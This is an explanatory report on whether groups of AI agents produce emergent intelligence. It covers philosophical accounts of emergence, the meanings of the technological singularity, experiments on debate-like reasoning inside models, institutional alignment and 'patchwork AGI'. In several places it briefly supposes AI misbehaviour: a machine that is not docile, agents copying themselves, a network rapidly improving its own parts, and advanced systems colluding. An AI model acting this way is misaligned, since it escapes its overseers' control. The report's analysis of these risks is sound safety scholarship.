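# Emergent intelligence in groups of AI agents and its links to the technological singularity and AI safety

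## What emergence, agent collectives and the singularity mean

Emergent intelligence in groups of AI agents is the supposed ability of many AI systems, working together, to do what none of them can do alone. It matters for AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because testing one system may reveal little about how a thousand behave together. It is also linked to the technological singularity, a hypothetical period of change so fast that people living before it cannot predict what follows. Some writers think groups of agents will bring about a singularity or will themselves be one. Others expect them only to speed up work, or to cause harm without a singularity. Much of the disagreement arises because people use terms differently, especially "emergence" and "singularity".

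### Agents and groups of agents

A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what text comes next. By itself, it produces an answer and stops. Engineers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in an ordinary program called a harness. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as an equation in which an agentic language model equals a language model plus a harness. The harness writes the model's input, processes its output, runs whatever tool the output calls for, such as a web search or a piece of code, and feeds the result back in. This loop repeats until the task is complete, without a person having to direct the steps. An agent is therefore an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions and using tools.

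An agent is distinct from the model it runs on. A hundred agents can run on a hundred copies of one model and differ only in their instructions, documents and tools. When someone reports that a group did what "no member" could do, "member" means an agent with one particular set of instructions and documents. A single agent with better instructions or more time might have done just as well.

Suppose the managers of a hospital have 600 contracts with suppliers and want to know which ones allow a price rise without notice. One agent could read them one by one. The simplest way to use several agents is to have an orchestrator and workers. The orchestrator is an agent or program that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Here it gives thirty contracts to each of twenty workers, each worker returns the clauses it finds, and the orchestrator merges them into one list. The orchestrator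 need not start with a fixed set of workers. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) points out that agents can now copy themselves, give the copies subtasks and combine the results.

In an open discussion, nobody divides the work. Five agents read the same unclear clause, each posts an interpretation, and they respond to one another until they agree or a vote decides. In a market, prices rather than a manager determine which agent does what. The hospital offers a fee per contract, agents bid for the batches they can process cheaply, and an agent that gets a contract in Portuguese pays another agent to translate it.

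All of these are agent collectives, meaning sets of agents that exchange messages, work or payments. The term also covers sets that nobody designed. For example, if the suppliers have their own sales agents, those agents and the hospital's agents form a collective as soon as they start negotiating.

Measurement can partly settle whether such a set acts as a unit or just runs side by side. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used information theory to test for structure in a group's behaviour beyond that of the separate agents. Groups with no special instructions showed strong joint patterns over time but little coordination towards a goal. When Riedl gave each agent a persona, the agents settled into stable, distinct roles. When he also told them to think about what the other agents might do, their contributions began to complement one another. So prompts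 alone can move a group from an aggregate towards an integrated collective, though a tightly integrated group can still perform its task badly.

### Emergence

Researchers who study single language models often use "emergence" for an ability that is missing in small models and appears in large ones. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The three researchers object to calling this emergence because in complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, a sudden jump is neither necessary nor sufficient. Emergence there requires a new, shorter description of the whole that predicts its behaviour without tracking the parts. For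 example, an engineer who designs a water pipe works with pressure and flow and ignores the positions of the molecules.

Arguments about agent collectives use the word in this older way, for something that belongs to a whole made of many parts. The best-known defence of this idea in physics is *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972). Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and work back up to the world. His most striking example was superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials. Physicists had all the laws they needed to explain it thirty years before they managed to do so. Anderson was more careful than many who cite him, and doubted that the mathematics of simple matter had any useful parallel in culture or biology, beyond the general lesson that taking a system apart is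 far easier than predicting it from its pieces.

Anderson's argument leaves open whether the calculation is just very long or doesn't exist at all. In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2002) separates these possibilities. A phenomenon is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from the truths about the level below. It is weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected, given the principles of the lower level.

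Whether a property is unexpected depends on the observer. Another philosopher, Bedau (1997), offered a stricter test in *Weak Emergence*. Suppose the parts of a system change according to a rule D. A large-scale state P of the system is weakly emergent if and only if P can be derived from D and the system's external conditions, such as its starting state, but only by simulation, which means stepping through what every part does, moment by moment. The test concerns which derivations exist, so neither ignorance nor a slow computer makes a property emergent. Even a computer of unlimited speed would have to go through all the steps.

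Bedau's main illustration is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every tick a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours were alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three were. Some patterns are easy to predict. A row of three living cells, for example, alternates for ever between a row and a column. The R pentomino, a pattern of five cells, is much harder to predict. It spreads and throws off smaller patterns, then settles down after 1,103 ticks. The rule fully determines that outcome, but as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether the pattern will grow indefinitely is to run it.

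Requiring only that the whole has a property its parts lack is a much weaker condition. *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, by Bedau, gives the example of a circle. A single point has no shape, but anyone who knows that all the points are the same distance from a centre can see at once that they form a circle. Bedau calls such properties "resultant". Many things that groups of agents do are also resultant. Suppose one of the hospital's contracts allows price rises "as set out in the framework agreement", and the framework agreement is in another worker's batch. By combining the two reports, the orchestrator finds a clause that neither worker could have found, but this result is unsurprising.

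Strong emergence has fewer supporters than weak emergence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* distinguishes the two by whether they are compatible with physicalism, the thesis that fundamental physical facts wholly determine everything in nature. Weak emergence is compatible with it, but strong emergence is not. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He expects that a being that knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce all of economics. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and complains that its defenders keep citing the same few papers, which were about twenty-five years old when he wrote.

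The arguments about AI agents depend only on weak emergence. The claims that groups solve harder problems or go wrong in new ways don't require a group to have any power independent of its agents, so a reader can take them seriously without believing in strong emergence. The behavior of a collective of software agents is also unusually well suited to being derived from its parts, because an engineer with the models, the harness code, every outside input and the random numbers could in principle rerun the system and get the same messages.

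But even pure noise can pass Bedau's test for weak emergence, since there may be no shortcut to working it out either. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain therefore also requires the large-scale states to be compressible, meaning that some description shorter than a full record captures them. A weakly emergent system can still be predictable in its general behaviour. Bedau describes a variant of Life in which birth and survival both require exactly three living neighbours. Every starting pattern he considers soon collapses into a few small remnants. If both numbers are two, almost every pattern spreads as endless chaos. In each variant, the details can be found only by running it, but anyone who has watched a few dozen runs can predict the general outcome.

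This seems to be the right model for what developers can hope to learn about groups of agents. They can run many groups and collect rules of thumb, much as people know from experience that a rock will break a window. But these rules of thumb hold only for the system as observed. A small change to the rule for a single cell turned collapse into chaos, and a new version of a language model changes the rule for every agent that runs on it.

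In this report, emergence means a property of a group that no member has and that arises from how the members interact. Collective intelligence is the ability of a group, taken as one unit, to solve problems. The 2026 survey *Multi-Agent Systems* comes close to combining the two by defining the emergence of collective intelligence as the appearance of new abilities, beyond those of any single agent, through repeated interaction. This definition sets no condition on whether the new abilities can be derived from what is known about the individual agents. Showing that groups can do more than their members therefore does not require showing that the gain was unforeseeable. The claim that nobody can foresee a group's conduct needs separate evidence, because high scores do not establish it.

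### Singularity

The statistician Good (1965) made the oldest of the arguments now associated with the word "singularity", though he did not use the word in it. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far exceeds any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design machines better than people can, including machines better than itself, and these could do the same in turn. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

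"Unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine's ability to build a better one doesn't determine how much better the new machine will be, or how soon it will come. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) reproduces a version of the argument by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that shows the missing premise. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that machines take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so speed would pass every limit in four years.

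The sum works only if each doubling needs the same amount of research. If each needs twice as much as the one before, the extra work cancels the extra speed and every doubling takes two years, which is ordinary exponential growth. If the work more than doubles each time, progress slows. Hutter finds the argument compelling but expects physical limits to prevent a literal infinity. He thinks the change could be enormous long before any such limit applied.

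He also separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. The distinction matters for groups because more computing power makes minds faster or more numerous, but not necessarily better. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. A thousand copies of an agent that cannot solve a problem might also fail, or they might succeed if what they lacked was someone to divide the work.

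Vinge gave "singularity" its second meaning, a horizon of prediction. He started from Good's runaway process and thought that people living before it could know very little about what came after, because it is a point at which "our models must be discarded". He compared the change to the rise of human beings among the animals and noted that science-fiction writers, who extrapolate for a living, had begun to feel an opaque wall across the future. In this sense, a singularity depends on what forecasters can predict as well as on technology. Hutter makes the related point that if everything in a society of artificial minds sped up uniformly, its members might notice nothing, while people outside might see only noise.

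The third meaning is accelerating change. Vinge traced it to a conversation in which the computing pioneer John von Neumann spoke of ever faster progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge added that von Neumann apparently meant normal progress, without superhuman minds. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularised the idea in two books with many growth curves. According to the economist Robin Hanson's figures, which Hutter reports, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the Old Stone Age and every 900 years after farming began, and has doubled every fifteen years since industrialisation. Hutter warns that such plots depend on which data the author selects. A curve that doubles at a constant rate looks the same at every point and stays finite at every date. A growth curve reaches a singularity only if its doubling times shrink fast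 enough, and the curve alone gives no reason why they should.

The three meanings describe different things, and one can happen without the others. An economy could accelerate for a century in ways that everyone foresaw, and an intelligence explosion could stop early and leave a world that people from before it would still recognise. Below, "intelligence explosion" means Good's process, in which AI improves AI and each gain makes the next come sooner. "Technological singularity" means Vinge's horizon, which writers usually attribute to such an explosion.

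Groups were part of the subject from the start. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that are "awake", large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Of the projects he discussed, he thought the worldwide Internet was moving fastest and might lead to the singularity first. He also proposed that researchers treat a well-connected human team as a "combination organism" more effective than its members. The intelligent agents in Vinge's network were millions of people connected by computers. Since 1993, software has become able to take the place of many of those people.

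### Three claims that people run together

The argument that groups of agents lead to a singularity, and then to danger, contains three separate claims. The capability claim is that groups can do more than their individual members. The feedback claim is that this gain speeds up further gains. The safety claim is that nobody can infer a group's behavior from its members. Each claim can be true while the other two are false.

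The hospital's contract readers show only the first. Together they find a clause that no single worker could find. But finding it doesn't help produce better agents, and their behavior is unsurprising because a clerk can look up every clause they report. Evans and colleagues give a larger example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. They write that the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than he was. They count writing and bureaucracy among earlier "intelligence explosions", by which they mean the rise of a new social unit of thought. The scribe's office need not have been an explosion in Good's sense, because an office can outperform each of its clerks for centuries without making the next improvement arrive any sooner.

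Good's argument shows only the feedback step, and it needs only one machine to start. That machine improves its successor, the successor improves the next, and no group ever does anything that a single member could not. The danger Good mentions, that the machine might not be docile, is a property of that one machine, so people could in principle discover it by studying the machine by itself.

A hypothetical pair of online booksellers with simple pricing agents illustrates the safety step. One agent always sets its price 2% below the rival's, while the other, whose seller has a better reputation, always sets its price 10% above the rival's. Tested against a fixed price, either agent adjusts once and stops. When they run against each other, every round multiplies the price by 0.98 × 1.10, or 1.078, so a book that starts at €20 costs about €855 after fifty rounds. The pair has no new ability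 and neither agent is improving itself, yet the result is absurd and neither test revealed it. Bedau states the general principle that when a part's behaviour depends on its neighbours, knowing how it behaves in isolation or in a few simple settings does not tell you how it will behave in all settings. A person who saw both pricing rules could catch this problem with one multiplication. When language models set the prices, there is no such product to calculate, so the practical course is to run the agents together and observe what happens.

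Evidence for one step therefore does not carry over to the next. If a team of agents beats a single agent on some test, that result supports the capability step. It supports the feedback step only if the tested ability is useful for building better AI and the difficulty of finding improvements does not grow faster than the team. Similarly, a good argument that no explosion is coming does not weaken the evidence from the two booksellers.

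Current writers combine the three claims in five main ways. Evans and colleagues expect the next intelligence explosion to take the form of a growing society of people and agents, similar to the "global brain" of linked people and computers that earlier writers imagined. Others think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do the range of intellectual tasks that people do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of networked agents, none of which is general on its own. A third view is that the explosion will come from AI research itself, once very many AI systems do research at the same time and each advance comes sooner. Sceptics reply that adding agents speeds up only work that can be divided among them, so they expect faster progress but no explosion. Some safety researchers leave the singularity out of their arguments because they think that agents with ordinary abilities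 can do serious damage once they interact.

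## The view that the next intelligence explosion will be social

The case for a plural singularity rests largely on a short essay that Evans and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. They expect the next intelligence explosion to grow out of eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents, and they compare its growth to that of a city. They reject the usual picture of one enormous mind that keeps improving itself. In September 2026, two of them returned to the subject with an essay for the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays from the AI company Google DeepMind. In that essay, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI itself may arrive as a society of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model.

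### The argument

The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units, not from better individual brains.
2. Human intelligence is therefore already collective.
3. AI inherits this collective intelligence, because language models learn from what people have written.
4. So the next leap will be plural too.

To support the first premise, Evans and colleagues point out that primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group rather than the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let knowledge accumulate across generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy moved coordination into institutions that outlast their members.

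The primate example fits badly. It comes from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's hypothesis that life in larger groups favoured larger brains. If he is right, individual brains did improve because of social life. Writing is a better example, since literate people inherit much the same brains as ancestors who had no writing.

The second premise could mean that groups can do what no member can, or that individuals can do what they do because a group taught them. The philosopher Christian List holds something close to the first view. In conversation with Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, he noted that people routinely attribute beliefs and goals to firms and states. This point is more about who acts than about how well they act, since a firm can have goals and pursue them badly. On the second reading, individuals can still use what they learned when the group is absent, as a castaway can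 still do the arithmetic he learned at school.

The difference matters for the third premise because a language model trained on the written record might be like the castaway, carrying the results of a whole society inside one system. If so, the next leap could come from a single machine even if the first three premises are all true. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), another essay for the DeepMind Institute, is more cautious and lists better coordination among agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, and AI that improves itself.

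Genewein's list also separates coordination from self-improvement, a distinction the social view tends to blur. Evans and colleagues imagine an agent that sets up a small society of perspectives to work on a hard problem. Any of these perspectives can set up a society of its own, and each society dissolves once its problem is resolved. This recursive delegation makes the next society better than the last only if somebody keeps what the earlier one learned and uses it to build better agents. Evans and colleagues add that the explosion is in a real sense "already here", citing debates inside models, people working with AI, and agents that copy themselves. None of these is evidence that each gain is making the next come sooner, which is what Good meant by an explosion.

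### Older versions of the idea

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky proposed in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents. Ananthaswamy (2026), in *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, quotes his condition that each agent does only something simple "that needs no mind or thought at all". Minsky wanted to explain intelligence, and he thought an explanation whose parts were already intelligent would be circular. The members of the new societies are language models that can already reason and converse. The social view therefore concerns how to get more intelligence and does not explain how intelligence arises.

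At the opposite scale, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen described a global brain, in which people and computers joined by the Internet come to function as a kind of nervous system for society as a whole. This idea is closely related to the mixed teams of people and AI that Evans and colleagues call "centaurs".

Hutter (2012) came closest to combining a society of agents with an intelligence explosion. He assumed a virtual world of software agents that cooperate, compete for resources, and are intelligent enough to build a more intelligent next generation. If everything in that world sped up together, the agents inside might notice nothing. Hutter uses information theory to explain why people outside could no longer follow what was happening. A society has many motives to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. He asks whether an intelligence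 explosion has happened if neither the insiders nor the outsiders experience one.

Hutter disagrees with Evans and colleagues about the future role of humans. He expects humans to play a shrinking part because the brain's capacity is limited. Connecting brains to computers would help only for a time, since only the artificial part would grow, until the biological part was superfluous. Evans and colleagues state that humans will stay involved, in various roles alongside the agents. They don't explain why a society with far faster members would keep giving work to slower humans, and their view needs such an explanation if humans and agents are to continue the explosion together.

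### Debate inside a single model

Most of the experimental support for the social view comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. The study examines reasoning models, which are language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. The hypothesis was that this training leads the models to write something like a conversation among several people as they reason, and that the conversation helps.

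The team gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and QwQ-32B (32 billion), and to four ordinary models. Among the four, DeepSeek-V3 shares a base model with DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct shares one with QwQ-32B, so these pairs allow a fairly close comparison.

To detect debate, the team had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, count four behaviours in each piece of working: asking a question and then answering it, shifting to another viewpoint, conflict between viewpoints ("Wait, that can't be right"), and reconciling them. Its ratings of these behaviours and of the emotional roles in the text agreed reasonably well with a human rater's, averaging 0.76 where 1 is perfect agreement. After adjusting for length, questions with answers appeared in DeepSeek-R1's working 35 percentage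 points more often than in DeepSeek-V3's. The gap was 21 points for shifts of viewpoint and 19 for reconciliation. Between QwQ-32B and its relative, the gaps ranged from 29 points for conflict to 46 for questions with answers. Conversational behaviour was also more common on harder problems.

The judge then divided each text among the voices it seemed to contain. It found five voices in DeepSeek-R1's working on one chemistry problem, including one that sceptically checked the steps and one that recalled similar reactions. It found one voice in DeepSeek-V3's working on the same problem, which V3 got wrong. Across all the texts, the voices in the reasoning models varied more in agreeableness and neuroticism, and less in conscientiousness, than those in the ordinary models.

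Kim and colleagues checked this method on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. The judge's estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two participants, so the check didn't test how often the judge would find several voices in one person's notes on a hard problem, such as a mathematician's, where words like "but" and "wait" are also common.

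The team also tried to show causation, using a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had derived from R1. They analysed it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features that researchers can turn up or down. From 32,768 features, they picked one that is active on words like "Oh!" when people take turns to speak. They then changed its strength while the model worked on 1,024 puzzles from the number game Countdown. For example, one puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and a solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

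Turning the feature up raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% and increased all four conversational behaviours. Turning it down reduced those behaviours and lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

So the feature clearly affects performance, though this is weaker evidence that debate does. When the team turned up randomly chosen conversational features, accuracy rose only about 4 points more than with random features of other kinds, so most of the gain seems specific to this marker of surprise. Turning up the marker also made the model check its results against the target nearly six more times per puzzle, which could help whether or not the text resembles a conversation. In the team's statistical analysis, about a fifth of the effect passes through checking and similar habits. They call the rest "direct", which means only that it didn't pass through the habits they measured. If internal debate had accounted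 for much of the model's original accuracy, suppressing the feature should probably have lowered accuracy by more than three points.

The training experiments are more persuasive. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model that had not been trained to follow instructions, by rewarding it for correct answers to Countdown puzzles and, slightly, for correct format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% over 250 steps. Self-questioning and conflict between viewpoints also became more common during training, although the researchers rewarded neither.

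They then prepared copies of the model in two ways before giving them the same training. One group first learned from worked examples written as a dialogue among several characters, and the other from correct solutions to the same problems written in a single voice. After 40 steps of training, the dialogue group reached 38% and the monologue group 28%. With a different small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the two groups reached 40% and 18% after 150 steps. Since both sets of examples covered the same problems and gave correct answers, the conversational form itself appears to have helped. Models that had learned from puzzle dialogues also improved faster than unprepared ones at telling true political headlines from fabricated ones. However, the unprepared Qwen model eventually caught up on the puzzles, so in that case the dialogues sped up learning but did not raise the final score.

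Evans and colleagues overstate this work when they cite it as showing that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks. The interventions used models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, mostly on one number game. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the evidence is a statistical association between conversational text and correct answers.

### Whether several voices amount to several agents

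Even if the effect is real and as large as its discoverers think, it concerns one model writing one text. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether that text is a discussion among simulated people or a single mind's simulation of a discussion. Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI (2026), leans towards the second reading. In his view, a model has to represent other perspectives and other minds within its own picture of the world to solve hard problems.

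The second reading seems safer for predictions about groups of agents. The voices in a reasoning model share parameters, a reward, and access to everything the others have written, whereas separate agents can keep documents private, misread messages from strangers, or work for rival companies. In the hospital example, each worker sees only its own thirty contracts, and the orchestrator has to piece together what they report. The study of internal debate doesn't examine that kind of difficulty, which is most of what makes real groups hard to run.

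If one model can act as its own critic, groups of agents may even be less necessary, because a developer has less reason to pay for a second agent to do the criticising.

There is some support for the idea that whether a group counts as one agent or many depends on how it is described. Ananthaswamy reports a 2025 result by researchers in Canada and Germany, who studied simple agents, such as bees, that follow simple rules for interacting with one another. They showed that a swarm of these agents is mathematically equivalent to one larger agent dealing with many environments in parallel. It would take a further argument to extend this result to language-model agents with different instructions, private information and owners who disagree. For designers, the study of internal debate suggests that a group whose members really differ and challenge one another may do better than one whose members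 agree politely, but only experiments on actual groups can show whether this works.

### The analogy with evolution

The other main support for the social view comes from biology. Evans and colleagues place AI in a series of "major evolutionary transitions", citing a 1995 paper in *Nature* by the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith. In such a transition, separate living things combine into a new kind of individual. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* (2026) gives two examples: simple cells that absorbed others and became the complex cells of plants and animals, and single cells that joined to form bodies. It also describes a September workshop, funded in part by Google, at which Evans, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and others tried applying this idea to people and AI.

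Szathmáry and Maynard Smith observed that, after many of these transitions, parts that once reproduced on their own could reproduce only within the larger whole. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria and can no longer live outside a cell. Most worker ants pass on their genes only by helping to raise their relatives. This loss of independence makes the whole much more stable, because a part that can multiply only when the whole does has little to gain from benefiting at its expense.

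AI agents don't lose the ability to reproduce independently when they join a group. Evans and colleagues stress how easily agents copy themselves, and an operator could copy a contract-reading agent out of the hospital's network in the morning and have it working for a supplier by the afternoon. The number of copies depends on how useful people find the agent, and hardly at all on what happens to any one network. People don't give up having children when they join a firm, either. So neither the people nor the agents in the proposed human-AI society meet the condition that made cells and ant colonies cohere.

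A city or a market is a better comparison because its members can leave. Evans and colleagues themselves use the city as a comparison. But it suggests less, since a city can grow for centuries, with many of its people working against one another, without becoming an individual with a mind of its own.

Inferring a future transition from past ones is also problematic, because the list of major transitions contains only the successes. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith wrote that theory gives no reason to expect living things to become more complex over time. The list is evidence that transitions can happen, but not that another is due or that it would be quick.

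If the analogy with mitochondria held closely, people might not welcome the result. Evans told the Santa Fe Institute that in this frame AI "in some sense becomes part of us". But the bacteria that became mitochondria lost most of their genes and all of their independence, and we can't tell from the biology whether people would correspond to the host cell or to the bacteria.

### Collective stupidity

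The network scientist Petter Holme admires Evans's research but doubts this argument. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, Holme (2026) accepts that people together solve problems that no individual can, but argues that groups also have mechanisms of collective stupidity. He cites the diminishing returns of academic science as one sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale well. He suggests that a surplus of collective intelligence may have brought humanity to its present knowledge, which people then fed into AI, and that collective intelligence and collective stupidity may now roughly cancel out. If so, AI agents modelled on human society would face the same limit.

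Holme argues only that the historical record fits both stories. He would prefer that people stop arguing from analogies with human society, including his own, because commercial pressure may soon make AI unlike a human group. He also distrusts forecasts of breakthroughs from people with a stake in them. The *Science* essay's three authors all list an affiliation with Google, which is a reason to look for independent tests but not evidence that they are wrong.

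Supporters of the social view can partly answer that collective stupidity is a design fault that engineers can correct. Evans and colleagues do not claim that every group of agents will be intelligent. They complain that today's reasoning models produce something like the transcript of a town meeting, and they want designers to borrow hierarchy, specialisation and structured disagreement from a century of research on teams. Kim and colleagues likewise warn of the "echo chamber" in which a model goes along with a misleading first claim.

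That is reasonable, but it changes the argument. The original claim was that intelligence has always grown through social organisation and will do so again. The new claim is that well-designed groups of agents will outperform badly designed ones, and perhaps single agents too. This is much easier to believe, but it needs to be established by experiment for each kind of group, and it gives no particular reason to expect an intelligence explosion.

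### Institutional alignment

The safety proposal doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, so it may hold up better than the rest of the view. Developers commonly align a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and think it cannot scale to billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment" instead, arguing that human societies depend less on individual virtue than on lasting institutions with defined roles and norms. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury are supposed to do, whoever holds those positions.

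For the hospital, this could mean that one agent reads contracts, a second approves price changes and a third makes payments. The software would refuse any payment the second agent had not approved. The people in charge would then have to worry less about each agent's character and more about what each agent is allowed to do. In government, Evans and colleagues suggest that a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm for discriminatory effects, and that a court's AI could examine an executive agency's risk assessments. They appeal to the founders of the United States, who wanted the parts of government to check each other's power.

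The complaint that correcting individual models does not scale is only half right. Where many agents share a model, training that improves it improves them all at once. But such training may miss problems that arise only when agents interact, such as the two booksellers' runaway prices. A rule about the interaction, such as a cap on how far a price may move in a day, can prevent problems of this kind.

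Roles also cannot replace the alignment of individual agents. The approving agent protects the hospital only if it examines what it approves, and a courtroom can have every role filled and still fail because its judges are corrupt. Institutions usually work by making misconduct harder to commit and easier to detect, on the assumption that most members will mostly do their jobs. Whether AI agents would check one another is a separate dispute. It seems best to treat institutional alignment as an addition to training single models, even though its proponents present it as an alternative.

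Another difficulty is deciding who is responsible for what an agent network does. In the DeepMind Institute essay, Bratton and colleagues locate the network's intelligence in "the embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms of the scaffold", and they think performance doesn't depend directly on whether a person, an AI or a mixed group fills a role. The consultant Mark Neely agrees about the quality of the work but not about accountability. *Agent networks* (Neely, 2026) argues that although a regulator can't inspect an assembly of models and tools that keeps re-forming itself, it can still ask who designed the layer that coordinates them, what that layer has permission to do, and who answers when it does something nobody intended. Neely thinks a named person has to own the system, regardless of who or what fills the roles in it.

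## The view that general intelligence may first appear in a network of limited agents

A narrower claim, which does not rely on a theory of evolution or civilisation, is that the first AGI may be a network of agents, none of which is general by itself. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call such a network a patchwork AGI. They think it could do all the tasks people routinely perform, even if no single agent in it could do them all.

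Tomašev and colleagues care about this possibility because developers mostly train and test one model at a time. If general ability first appears through interaction between models, those tests will miss it. The hypothesis therefore concerns safety as well as capability. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion, although Tomašev and colleagues also worry that a patchwork AGI might rapidly improve its own parts and structure.

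### How limited agents could add up to a general one

The argument starts from the observation that AI models have uneven abilities. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, a model could reason at doctoral level about a hard problem and then make a trivial mistake on an easier one, and most models struggled with software tasks that take a person more than three hours. Agents differ even more than models do, because engineers build each harness for a particular kind of work. A harness for contract review might make the agent quote a clause before interpreting it, which helps with contracts but hinders other work.

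Specialists become useful to one another once they can hand over work. An agent that receives a task can route it to whichever agent has the most skill or the right tool. If no agent can do the whole task, the first agent can split it up or restate it. Agents must be able to find and understand each other to do this, so Tomašev and colleagues emphasize shared protocols. The Model Context Protocol connects AI systems to data sources, and Agent2Agent lets agents communicate. They suggest that the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvement in the agents themselves.

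Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B, which can search, for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the market news to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. They conclude that the collective has an ability, financial analysis, that none of the four agents has.

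That is true of these four agents as they are equipped, but they differ mainly in their tools. If the owner gave agent A a search tool, a document reader and permission to run code, it might write the report alone. The example therefore supports the claim that a group can do more than its members, but it does not show that the job needs a group. The result is also what Bedau would call resultant, since anyone who knew what the four agents could do would expect them to produce the report. A patchwork AGI might simply be a very long list of skills with good connections between them, though it would be surprising that the list became complete without anyone planning it.

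The reason to build specialists is economic. A leading model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often buy a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if leading models became much cheaper, Tomašev and colleagues expect custom models to remain slightly cheaper. This demand would produce a large population of specialists, along with software to route work among them. On this view, AGI is a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which people mostly direct and check the work.

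However, cheap general agents can eliminate the market for specialists even while the specialists remain cheaper, because the saving may be too small to justify finding and testing one. Suppose a general agent charges the hospital €2 to read a contract and a specialist charges 20 cents. For 600 contracts, the specialist saves €1,080, which may well be worth the effort. If the prices fall to 2 cents and 1 cent, the saving is €6, and nobody will bother to look for a specialist.

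### Drexler's services and the case for agents

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed something similar six years earlier in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that minds with long-term goals are only a small part of the range of possible advanced AI systems, and described AI systems as products that perform services. An excellent translation system might need deep knowledge of history and chemistry, but it needs no goal beyond translating the text.

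Drexler called his alternative Comprehensive AI Services. He pictured all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together, and each service as a tile covering part of it. Gaps between tiles are tasks that no service can yet do. One service develops new services on request, which fills these gaps. Drexler held that a broad, integrated and extensible set of services already amounts to general artificial intelligence, even though it contains no general agent.

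He expected specialisation because many bodies of knowledge barely depend on one another, so there is little benefit in having the same person or system handle the daily work of both organic chemistry and financial management. He also cited a translation network that chose among thousands of small "expert" components, which came to specialise during training although nobody had assigned them specialities. However, these experts were all parts of one trained system, so a developer may be able to get the benefits of specialisation inside a single model, without needing a network of agents.

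Drexler both predicted and recommended this arrangement. People would choose the services, test them before release and decide what they were for. He thought collusion among advanced systems would be easy to disrupt. Tomašev and colleagues are more worried about a network that assembles itself.

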